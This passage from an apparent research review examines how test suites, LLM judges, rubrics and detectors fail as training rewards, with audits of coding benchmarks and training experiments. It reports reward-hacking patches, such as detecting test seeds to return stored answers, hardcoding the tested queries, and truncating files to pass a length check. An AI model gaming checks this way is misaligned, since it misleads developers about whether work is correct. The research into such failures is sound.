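Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe the problem with three nested sets of behavior:

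$$\mathcal{B}(\text{tests}) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(\text{task}) \subseteq \mathcal{B}(\text{reference fix})$$

The tests check part of what the task requires, while the reference fix meets all the requirements and also includes some incidental choices by its developers. A patch that passes the tests but differs from the reference is wrong if the difference violates a requirement, and a valid alternative if it involves only those incidental choices. Yao and colleagues report that PatchDiff, an earlier tool for comparing patches with reference fixes, could confirm an error in only 28.6% of the differing patches under review.

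This is why the last column of the table is the safer reading of Rajan's audit. Rajan also read Sonnet 4's passing patches and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). Nobody read the 179 differing patches from Sonnet 5.5. The audit can also undercount differences, because a dozen inputs may miss a real one. All 49 tasks come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects.

### Wrong patches that tests had already rewarded

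An attacker's success rate measures what a test suite permits. Rajan used released training data to see what tests had accepted from models that were trying to do the task. The SWE-smith project published 5,016 trajectories, or records of an agent's work on a task, that its developers used to fine-tune the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B. They included each trajectory because its patch passed the tests. They were selecting examples rather than using reinforcement learning, but a gap in the tests lets wrong patches through in the same way.

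Rajan set aside patches identical to the reference fix, about 7% of those that could be extracted, and ran 873 of the others alongside the reference. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the 169 and judged 60 to be wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873) and 91 to be harmless differences in things like ordering or formatting. The other 18 were unclear. In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did.

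Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed the same cases without seeing those verdicts. Both models called the same 56 patches wrong (6.4%), and 92 (10.5%) were called wrong by at least one model. No person labeled any of the cases, and both reviewers come from the same model family, so they may make the same mistakes.

One of the wrong fixes skips the data path that the test checks. Another detects the test's random seeds and returns answers from a stored table. Others look like ordinary mistakes. In one, a login service no longer checks that requests arrive over an encrypted connection.

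Two other training sets gave lower figures. In trajectories from R2E-Gym, the first review judged 26 of 485 patches wrong (5.4%). In Open-SWE-Traces, a set from Nvidia, stricter reviews confirmed that 9 of 384 were wrong (2.3%). Counting every patch that only one reviewer judged wrong would raise the figure to 4.4%. Two of the nine came from tasks whose tests checked only unrelated work that developers had included in the same change, so a patch that ignored the issue earned full reward.

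All of these patches had passed, so the percentages roughly estimate the hacked share, which is low. That share can still grow if leakage is positive, and audits of finished patches don't measure leakage. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training and cites mixed evidence. A comparison on MBPP found a difference of 0.20 points on held-out problems, while Arctic-SWE reported gains from strengthened tests.

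### Newer benchmarks and conflicting estimates

Rajan also attacked four benchmarks released in 2026, this time counting a hack only if the patch failed an additional test that the reference passed. Sonnet 5.5 generally got one attempt per task without seeing the tests and one after reading them.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Tasks attacked | Hackable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | large changes to existing projects | 100 | 23 (23%) |
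| DeepSWE 1.1 | original tasks with purpose-written tests | 112 | 9 (8.0%) |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | work at a command line | 62 | 2 (3.2%) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | scientific results | 67 | 1 (1.5%) |

These rates are lower bounds and aren't comparable with the 57.8% above, which counted any difference from the reference. On SWE-bench Pro V2, another 35 tasks had a passing patch that Rajan's checks could not classify. One confirmed hack replaced a query rewriter with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another implemented a security option that rejected only the two dangerous arguments in the tests. The Terminal-Bench hacks all came from an attacker that had read the grader.

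Rajan added a check for graders of scientific results that doesn't need an attacker. It takes the reference's correct output, damages it in known ways, such as rescaling it or shuffling its rows, and runs the damaged versions through the grader. Five of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong outputs. One checked only the number of rows in each table and the minimum value, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the optimum were not numbers. The one-shot attacks had found none of these five, probably because an attacker looks for an easy way to pass and has no reason to test every tolerance.

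Estimates of how often real submissions are wrong differ enormously. For each passing submission, Yao and colleagues had a model write tests for requirements stated in the task, discard any that the reference failed, and run the rest on the submission. A separate model then rejected tests that demanded more than the task did. This procedure refuted 34.4% of 4,487 passing submissions across five benchmarks:

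| Benchmark | Passing submissions | Refuted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (original version) | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

Most of the submissions come from DeepSWE, so it largely determines the overall figure. One refuted DeepSWE program had to compress data more tightly than a baseline. It cut the end off a valid compressed file until the file was short enough. This made the file unreadable, but the official test compared only lengths.

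Rajan confirmed 12 wrong patches (0.9%) among 1,344 that had passed on the same benchmark. The two audits covered different models and submissions, but their different standards of proof probably explain much of the gap between 0.9% and the 43.5% that Yao and colleagues refuted. In Rajan's sample, 542 patches (40%) differed from the reference on a requirement the task states, which is close to Yao and colleagues' figure. Two model reviewers both called 47 of those wrong, and a stricter review confirmed 12 of them. Rajan calls the 0.9% a lower bound. The true rate could lie almost anywhere between 0.9% and 43.5%, and narrowing that range would take people who know the software well enough to judge the disputed cases.

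The estimate for SWE-bench Verified has more support. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla et al., 2026) cites earlier work in which 7.8% of SWE-bench patches counted as correct despite failing the developers' full test suite.

### Whether loose tests raise leaderboard scores

If gaps in tests inflate scores, models should do better on hackable tasks. Rajan checked this with the public results of 134 systems on the 49 audited tasks. Sonnet 5.5 had hacked 28 of these tasks in its first run. The systems' pass rate on those 28 was 28.6 percentage points higher than on other tasks that people had rated equally difficult, and 130 of the 134 systems did better on the hacked tasks.

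Most of the gap can be explained by which tasks the attacker is able to pass. An attacker can hack a task only if it can get some patch past the tests, and tasks that one model can pass tend to be passable by others too. All 28 hacked tasks were among the 32 that Sonnet 5.5 passed at all. When Rajan compared the hacked tasks with random sets matched on difficulty and on whether the attacker could pass, a gap this large appeared 9% of the time (p = 0.09).

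Pooling the three attack runs gave a clearer result. Tasks hacked in at least two runs beat the matched random sets (p = 0.014), an effect Rajan describes as "real but modest". The comparison is still weak because Sonnet 5.5 hacked 35 of the 39 tasks it passed in any run. The number of systems adds little, since all 134 attempted the same 49 tasks and their agreement is weak evidence of how other tasks would behave.

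### Tests written to close the gaps

Many of the tests that models write to repair a test suite are wrong. Of 105 such tests by Sonnet 4 that clearly passed or failed on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed. One checked that a function for encoding web text decoded it. If a test like that were added to a pass/fail suite, correct patches would score 0, the same as broken ones.

Running every new test on the reference fix removes these failures. It doesn't remove tests that pass on both the reference fix and the wrong patch, which don't block the hack. Rajan's pipeline used a language model judge to decide whether a test blocked a given hack. Even after the reference check, the judge was wrong on 16 of the 42 positive verdicts that could be checked by execution. In the run without the reference check, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one. A later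 version ran each test on both patches and did much better, producing working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes that Rajan eventually found in the SWE-smith data.

That version had to block a wrong patch that was already known. Writing good tests in advance is harder. SWE-ABS, a method that strengthens a test suite before anyone submits a patch, caught only 9.9% of the submissions that Yao and colleagues had refuted on three benchmarks. Their own method, which examines only a few submissions per task and runs the resulting tests on all the others, caught 72.4%. About half of the submissions that each method rejected had survived the individual audit, often because the task description was ambiguous. A training run poses the same difficulty, since the policy keeps producing patches that the test writers have not seen.

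Strengthened tests also reject some correct work. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) re-examined 60 Django patches that passed the original tests but failed the strengthened tests from SWE-ABS. Eight were correct. Seven of these had failed over a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function, and the other had failed because the test was broken. Of 30 patches that passed both sets of tests, three were wrong.

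### Tests that reject correct programs

OpenAI found this opposite error in the original tests of SWE-bench Verified as well. At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests enforced particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task asks for type information to appear in diagrams, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test can run.

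The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a strong model kept failing them. It amounts to about 82 of the full 500 tasks, or 16%, not counting any flawed tasks among those OpenAI did not examine.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined 98 milestones in the SWE-Milestone benchmark and found hidden requirements of this kind in 25 of them. In each, a test depended on a name or file path that the description neither stated nor implied. Units of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without one.

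These rejections are systematic. A correct design with the wrong function name fails every time, so a policy can raise its reward by learning the names that the original developers used. OpenAI saw something similar in GPT-5.2. On a task whose tests required an unstated parameter, the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced that parameter.

Reviewers notice tests that reject correct solutions more easily than tests that accept wrong ones, because a task that a capable model repeatedly fails draws attention. One example is SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor to SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated in July 2026 that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. An audit led by AI agents found that tests that checked too little were the main fault in 4.1% of tasks, while human reviewers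 put the figure at 9.4%. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, then repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, with 23 engineers working a total of 404 hours. They attributed 141 of those cases to unstated requirements and only 34 to insufficient tests. After this repair, Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 sampled tasks. Reviewers who read a test suite apparently miss many gaps that a model can find by trying to exploit them.

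### Benchmarks at their ceiling

Saturation adds to these problems. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026, when OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. By then, many of the remaining failures reflected faulty tests, and every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce some reference fixes or task details from memory. Scores have since risen further. The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5 at 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 80.0% on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew that advice after its July audit.

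Repairing a benchmark can make it saturate sooner. Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions of 27 tasks. Every system they tested had previously failed 18 of these, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of tasks on the full repaired benchmark.

At that level, a pass/fail test suite provides almost no training signal for the same model. If each attempt passes with probability 0.994, all eight in a group pass with probability 0.994⁸ ≈ 95%, and GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rewards are identical. If some tasks are harder than others while the average stays the same, the share of uniform groups is even higher. For the weakest system in the comparison, which passes 87.2%, the same calculation gives about 33%, so tasks that are useless for training one model can still be useful for a weaker one. Dan and colleagues make a similar case for keeping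 the benchmark, because it still separates cheaper systems and scores on a subset of 51 hard tasks range from 52.9% to 98.0%.

### What maintainers would merge

Even a test suite without errors doesn't check whether code is readable, makes unnecessary changes or follows a project's conventions. To measure how much this matters, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

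METR found that maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for how strict the maintainers were. The adjustment was necessary because they accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that these projects had already adopted. On the adjusted scale, merge rates were 24.2 percentage points below the test scores. Maintainers rejected some patches over style or project standards. They found that others broke other code or failed to solve the issue, so part of the gap comes from faulty patches that passed the tests.

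The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, and they thought the tests had rejected valid work on only one of 27 issues. That is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, mostly because OpenAI had selected tasks that a strong model kept failing.

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may write cleaner code. The models also had no chance to respond to review, as a human contributor would, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the style problems. But a pass/fail reward still gives the same score to a patch that a maintainer would merge and one that the maintainer would send back, if both pass the tests.

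Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* presents a benchmark meant to grade this difference. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it combines hidden tests with a rubric that each project's maintainers wrote to cover matters such as style and the project's conventions. Cognition says the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, which would be hard to repeat for a training set with thousands of tasks.

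## Measured ties and ceilings in judges, rubrics and detectors

A judge that scores answers from 0 to 100 can in principle make much finer distinctions than a pass/fail test suite, which can give only two rewards. In practice, judges use only a few of the 101 possible scores and often give the same one to answers of different quality.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how often an LLM judge gives tied scores, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, and each answer had a reference score that stood in for its true quality. GPT-5 scored the answers one at a time and used only about 20 different values. Of the pairs of answers to the same prompt, 66.5% tied under GPT-5's scores, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores.

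The judge's scores tied much more often than the 5% expected of two independent scores drawn evenly from 20 values, because answers to the same prompt tended to get the same few scores. Twenty values would be plenty if the judge spread its scores out. Even a pass/fail grader that passes half of all outputs ties two independent ones only 50% of the time.

Landesberg measured the cost of these ties in best-of-four selection, where a system produces four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, choosing at random among ties. Recovery compares the judge's picks with random and perfect ones:

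$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of judge's picks} - \text{quality of random picks}}{\text{quality of best answers} - \text{quality of random picks}}$$

A judge can be measured by how much of the quality gap between a random pick and the best answer it recovers. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages about 0.74, so a judge that gives all four the same score recovers none of the gap to 0.90, while one that always picks the best answer recovers 100%. On this measure, GPT-5 recovered 21.0%.

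Checking the correlation across the whole dataset, as is common, would have missed the problem. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Most of that agreement concerned which prompts tend to get good answers, and the correlation among answers to the same prompt was only 0.27. GRPO subtracts the average reward for each prompt, so it also depends on differences between answers to the same prompt. But Landesberg studied selection and ran no training, so the 21.0% doesn't estimate how much a policy would learn from this judge.

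### Differences that a judge's scores leave out

A judge might tie two answers because it can't tell which is better, or because its scores don't express a difference it can detect. To find out which, Landesberg showed GPT-5 7,000 pairs of answers side by side and asked it to choose A, B or a tie:

| Method | Tied pairs | Recovery (best of two) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores from 0 to 100 | 59.8% | 21.1% |
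| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the separate scores tied although the reference scores favored one answer. With both answers in view, GPT-5 picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time. It did best when the difference in quality was large, so it could detect many real differences that its scores had left out. (About 500 of the 7,000 pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, which made the overall recovery figures look better than they would on similar answers.)

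When Landesberg also forced the scores into 20 bins, the tie rate on 3,741 prompts went from 65.1% to 65.2% and recovery stayed at 20.7%. GPT-5 was already using only about 20 values, so the bins removed almost no detail, and the result isn't evidence that resolution doesn't matter. It does show that a 101-level scale gains nothing over a 20-level one if the judge never uses the extra levels.

Adjusting the scores afterward doesn't restore the missing detail either. Landesberg tested corrections that keep scores in the same order and so can't break ties. Across five judges, these changed recovery by an average of −0.3 percentage points. A correction that also used answer length broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points, but the judges' preferences then agreed with the reference 3.7 points less often. A policy trained on such a score could earn extra reward just by changing the length of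 its answers.

On a 500-prompt sample, the judge's top-scoring answer tied with at least one other 99% of the time. Scoring each answer five times and averaging the results cut that to 29%, but the accuracy of the final choice rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so much of the new difference between scores was probably noise.

Direct comparison did worse than separate scoring in a smaller test, where two judges compared all six possible pairs among four answers. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 12.3% from comparisons and 26.2% from scores on 100 prompts, and GPT-5 recovered 68.6% and 79.8% on 40 prompts. These small samples are hard to generalize from, because GPT-5's 79.8% is far above its 21.0% on the main benchmark, but they show that the large gain on single pairs may not carry over to larger groups. The number of judgments is another obstacle, since a GRPO group of eight outputs needs eight scores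 but 28 comparisons.

### Reading the judge's probabilities

Direct comparison may help a judge detect differences that it would miss when reading either answer alone, so it leaves doubt about what the judge can detect from single answers. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) avoids this problem by looking for hidden preferences in the scores a judge gave to single answers.

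Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could write. Developers usually keep only the most likely score. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and gives another a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, so they tie. Averaging the scores by probability gives 7.4 and 6.6, so the first answer ranks higher.

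Wang and colleagues tested this on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of responses with a known better one. They also lengthened the scale from 9 levels to 99. These are the resulting tie rates:

| Judge | Score used | 9 levels | 99 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | most likely | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | average, rounded to a whole number | 16% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | most likely | 35% | 24% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | average, rounded to a whole number | 26% | 7% |

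For GPT-4o, a longer scale did not reduce ties when developers kept only the most likely score, and accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. With averaging, the longer scale nearly eliminated ties. Llama-3.1-8B benefited from the longer scale with both methods, but much more with averaging.

The unrounded average also carried information about quality. When GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on the 9-level scale, the average was higher for the better response 72% of the time. A tie counts as half right in this test, so breaking ties on 17% of pairs with 72% accuracy should add about 0.17 × (72 − 50) ≈ 3.7 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.0 points, from 84.0% to 88.0%, so breaking ties accounts for nearly all of it. Since GPT-4o had read each response alone, its probabilities contained a preference that its written scores didn't show.

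Written reasoning can remove much of this information. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its judgment before scoring, the typical spread of its probabilities shrank from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the explanation has reached a verdict, the model puts most of its probability on one score, so averaging recovers little. They tried only one prompt design for each setting, so other forms of reasoning might preserve more of the spread.

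### Fewer ties without better rankings

A grader can produce many different scores and still rank outputs badly. *IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on research proposals, using peer reviews, citation counts and expert choices to decide which proposal was better. It measured tie rates for 21 graders that score one proposal at a time. Language model judges limited to whole-number ratings often gave exact ties in more than 40% to 60% of comparisons. General reward models, which output decimal scores, tied far less often.

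Yet on pairs based on peer reviews, the general reward models picked the better proposal between 48% and 52% of the time, about as often as guessing. Their decimal scores removed ties but gave almost no information about which proposal was better. The best plain judge, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 62.8%, with ties counted as half right.

Xin and colleagues then trained their own reward model on 19,670 pairs of proposals to score the better one higher. It gave the two proposals exactly the same score in at most 1.14% of pairs on every part of the benchmark, and its Qwen version picked the better proposal in 67.8% of the peer-review pairs. The model had both fine scores and training on the relevant differences, so its success doesn't show what finer scores would do alone.

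Most types of untrained grader could separate strongly rejected papers from other rejected papers, but struggled to separate the better ones. If judges have a similar ceiling during training, their scores may stop being useful as the policy improves.

Ties can also be checked against an outside measure of quality. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) did this for models that convert pictures of tables into text, using TEDS, an automatic measure that compares each result with the correct table on a scale from 0 to 1. Excluding identical outputs, the LLM judge tied 49.1% of pairs on one dataset and 37.5% on another. Among pairs whose TEDS scores differed by more than 0.05, it still tied 42.2% and 23.6%. These last two figures are closer to a rate of harmful ties than the overall figures are, because one table in each pair was measurably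 better. In a test on 40 sets of eight outputs, picking the output the judge scored highest was not reliably better than picking at random.

Some ties are correct, however, and *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) uses human preferences to identify them. A tie reflects people's uncertainty when they don't clearly prefer either answer, but it loses information when they agree on which one is better.

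### Why rubric ties grow as outputs improve

Adding criteria to a rubric increases the number of possible totals, but good outputs still bunch at the top. Take a rubric with ten equally weighted yes/no criteria, and suppose each output meets each criterion independently with probability p. Eleven totals are possible. Two outputs tie with probability

$$P(\text{tie}) = \sum_{k=0}^{10}\left[\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}\right]^2$$

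The term in brackets is the chance that one output meets exactly k criteria, and squaring it gives the chance that both do. The next table also shows how often two outputs get the same verdict on every criterion, and how often a group of eight is uniform:

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Outputs with full marks | Pairs that tie | Pairs with all ten verdicts the same | Uniform groups of eight |
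|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 17.6% | 0.1% | below 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 31.3% | 13.7% | 0.07% |
| 0.98 | 81.7% | 69.6% | 67.0% | 19.9% |

Outputs that tie at a score of 0.5 nearly always meet different criteria that add up to the same total. One answer might give the right dose and omit a warning, while another does the reverse. Unequal weights can separate these answers, and should if the dose matters more than the warning.

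When outputs have a 0.98 chance of meeting each criterion, most tied pairs have the same verdicts, usually ten passes, so weights can't separate them. Even if every combination of verdicts gave a different total, the tie rate would only fall from 69.6% to 67.0%. Separating these outputs would require harder criteria, new criteria or partial credit within the existing ones. A rubric that is far too hard has the same problem at the bottom of the scale. With a 0.02 chance of meeting each criterion, pairs also tie 69.6% of the time.

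Real criteria are correlated, so an answer that does well on one often does well on others. In the extreme case where an output meets either all ten criteria or none, the rubric works like a single pass/fail check, and pairs tie 50%, 82% and 96% of the time at the three probabilities. Correlation can push tie rates well above those calculated for independent criteria, even when the rubric is long and detailed.

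### What a detector's threshold trades

Detectors often start with a fine score and then discard most of it. *FlexGuard* (2026) presents a detector of harmful content that rates risk from 0 to 100. It flags anything at or above a threshold, which is 20 for strict enforcement, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. Consider four outputs with scores of 5, 35, 45 and 90:

| Enforcement | Threshold | Flagged | Not flagged |
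|---|---|---|---|
| strict | 20 | 35, 45, 90 | 5 |
| moderate | 40 | 45, 90 | 5, 35 |
| loose | 60 | 90 | 5, 35, 45 |

Lowering a detector's threshold catches more harmful outputs but also flags more harmless ones, so the policy loses reward for good work during training. Raising the threshold reduces these false flags but lets the policy earn reward for more harmful outputs. Either way, the detector still sorts outputs into only two levels, so changing the threshold moves the cutoff without adding finer distinctions.

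The threshold also limits how far training lowers the detector's score. If the detector looks for code that recognizes the tests, a policy under loose enforcement can earn full reward by lowering its score from 90 to 59, but it gains nothing more by lowering it to 5. If a score of 59 still means that the program probably cheats, the policy can keep cheating in a less obvious way without losing reward.

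When flags are rare, nearly all outputs tie. If a detector flags each output independently with probability f, two outputs tie with probability f² + (1 − f)², which is 82% when f is 10% and 98% when f is 1%. A detector for rare misconduct therefore starts close to its ceiling, and gets closer if training reduces the number of flags.

### Detector scores that pile up at 0 and 1

Developers could skip the threshold and use the detector's score directly as a reward. This helps only if intermediate scores are informative, and some recent detectors rarely produce them. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares two guards, which are detectors that screen content for harm. One writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. The other gives only a label, and its confidence matched its accuracy to within 4.3 percentage points on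 average.

This pile-up left almost no room to adjust the threshold, because no threshold can separate harmless and harmful items that both score 1. When the reasoning guard was allowed to wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless content, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content it catches.

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) found the same two-peaked scores and attributes them to the model's reasoning, which often already contains the answer by the time the model gives its label. The score then measures how well the label follows from that reasoning. This is nearly always close to certain, so the score no longer reflects any doubt about the original question. Wang and colleagues saw the same narrowing of scores when judges explained their reasoning before scoring.

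One remedy is to run the detector several times and average the scores. If the detector reasons separately in each of ten runs and classifies an output as harmful in seven, the average is about 0.7, even though each run gives a score near 0 or 1. Averaging restores some intermediate scores but takes several times as much compute. It doesn't correct an error that the detector makes on every run.

Confident errors are a separate problem from thresholds. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts how often guards are wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers tested, but it made substantially more of these errors than the paper's own guard. If a detector is more than 90% sure that a harmful output is safe, neither a moderately stricter threshold nor the raw score will do much to discourage that output.

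These papers study content moderation, where the text being screened doesn't change in response to the detector. None of them measures ties within a training group. Tightly clustered scores could cause more problems in GRPO than a binary flag would, because GRPO's normalization would turn even the gap between 0.001 and 0.002 into full-sized advantages.

### Errors from stronger models are harder to catch

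The ceilings described so far came from the grader, but a grader's accuracy also depends on which model's outputs it grades. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. Each judge received the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and wrote out its reasoning before marking the solution correct or incorrect.

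A judge's true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions it rejects. On mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Problem difficulty doesn't easily explain the drop, because the comparison used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution. Nearly all the judges showed the same pattern, which also appeared in general knowledge and language reasoning.

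Zhou and colleagues trace the change to the kinds of mistakes models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can spot without solving the problem. Strong models tend to make one early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it, producing a well-organized solution with a wrong answer. In a larger check, a separate model found fewer surface errors in stronger models' solutions.

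A judge that gets worse at rejecting wrong solutions can make training look more successful than it is. Suppose the judge accepts every correct solution, and a policy improves from 50% to 80% correct while the judge's true negative rate falls from 0.68 to 0.17. The average reward rises from 0.66 to about 0.97, which suggests near-perfect performance although a fifth of the solutions are wrong. J, the average reward gap between correct and wrong solutions, falls from 0.68 to 0.17, so training favors correct solutions much less strongly.

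A more capable judge helped little in the tested range. GPT-4o's advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B shrank as the models writing the solutions got stronger, because both judges accepted more of the errors. A judge given the correct answer wouldn't need to find the flaw in the reasoning, but many tasks have no reference answer.

The drop from 0.68 to 0.17 is between two different models, not one policy before and after training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured whether fixed test results understate errors in this way during reinforcement learning. A policy in training might make different mistakes from Qwen3-32B, and newer judges may catch more of them. Still, a judge's accuracy on the starting policy's outputs is weak evidence of its accuracy on later ones.

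### The graders compared

Audits of test suites usually count wrong programs rather than tied pairs, and studies of yes/no judges usually report accuracy rather than how often the judges tie. The error figures below can't be used to rank the graders by reliability, because the test-suite figure is a share of accepted patches and the figure for yes/no judges is a share of wrong solutions. Judges have two rows because they tie differently when they score on a numerical scale.

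| Grader | Usual levels | Tie rate | Accepted errors | Where the ceiling appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | 2 | unmeasured | 2.3% to 6.9% of passing patches in Rajan's audits of training data | nearly every program passes all tests |
| Rubric | 11 totals with ten equal yes/no criteria | 18% to 70% (calculated, not measured) | false-positive rates of 10.3% in medicine and 19.8% in science for a weak judge, as reported by Gupta and Joshi | most outputs meet every criterion |
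| Judge, yes/no | 2 | unmeasured | 32% to 83% of wrong mathematics solutions, depending on the model that wrote them (Zhou and colleagues) | wrong solutions become coherent enough to pass |
| Judge, numerical | about 20 values used on a 0 to 100 scale | 67% (Landesberg) | unmeasured | good answers receive the same few scores |
| Detector with a threshold | 2 | unmeasured | unmeasured in training; varies with the threshold | almost no outputs are flagged |

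## Training experiments with loose and strengthened tests

Audits can find wrong programs that a test suite would reward, but they can't show what a policy learns from those rewards. A more direct experiment is to train the same model twice on the same tasks and change only the tests. In one such experiment, stronger tests made almost no difference to models that wrote short Python functions, but in another they seemed to help a model that fixed bugs in large software projects.

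### Short Python functions

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP problems. In one arm, a program earned reward if it passed the problem's original tests, about three on average. In the other, it had to pass a different set of about 105 tests from an extension called MBPP+. Both arms used the same problems and the same five random seeds, and each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang then scored both arms on 292 held-out problems, using extended tests of the same kind.

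Before training, Zhang also ran an audit that needed little compute. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each model and, among those that passed the original tests, measured the share that failed the extended ones. The programs that failed are disputed passes and not necessarily wrong, because the extended tests contain mistakes too.

Zhang preregistered the main questions, fixing them and the method of analysis before collecting the data so that the results couldn't influence the choice of analysis. In the preregistered comparison for the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the arm with stronger tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher on held-out problems (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The plan had set 1.5 points as the largest acceptable loss from loose tests, and the upper bound on the loss was 0.75. But the model gained only 1.6 to 2.9 points from training, so a loss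 of 0.75 points would be between a quarter and a half of that gain.

About 15% of the programs rewarded by the original tests were disputed passes, and this share did not trend upward during training. Most came from problems that the audit had flagged. On those 77 problems, 45.9% of rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Across problems, the audit score and the later share of disputed passes had a rank correlation of 0.80, or 0.79 after accounting for difficulty.

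The other two models gave similar results. The first two rows of this table are preregistered and the last is exploratory:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and disputed passes | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Disputed share on flagged problems minus share on others | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
| Disputed passes that were truly wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |

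In a second preregistered experiment, Zhang doubled training to 800 steps for the DeepSeek and Llama models, with three new runs per arm, and again found no growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly informative, since the test would probably have detected a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, however, the test had about a 63% chance of missing a rise of four points over the whole run.

The exploratory results are weaker evidence because Zhang did these analyses after seeing the data. The arm with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training, but its held-out score was no better. To find out what had earned the extra reward, Zhang classified all 2,821 disputed passes from the main model under written rules, with a person ruling on each problem. Of these passes, 47.6% were truly wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). In most other cases, the extended tests were at fault: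 they rejected correct code, used inputs that the problem didn't allow, accepted only one convention or ran out of time. The estimate started at 68.8% and fell as the rules were expanded to cover more of these faults.

The stronger tests therefore withheld reward from some correct programs as well as wrong ones, which may have reduced the tests' benefit. But tests of the same kind also graded the held-out problems, which should have favored the arm trained with the stronger tests.

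Loose tests might still do harm on some kinds of problems. On held-out MBPP problems that the audit would have flagged, the arm with the original tests finished 1.60 points behind, compared with 0.03 points on the rest. But five problems accounted for 60% of that gap, and the gap was reversed for the DeepSeek model.

### Bug fixes in large projects

In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,861 tasks from three public training sets for coding agents. Each task had passed the usual check that its tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix. An agent based on the language model Qwen3.8-27B then wrote plausible but wrong patches, of the kind someone might write after reading only the issue, and ran them through the program that computes the training reward. On 5,351 tasks (30.0%), a wrong patch earned full reward.

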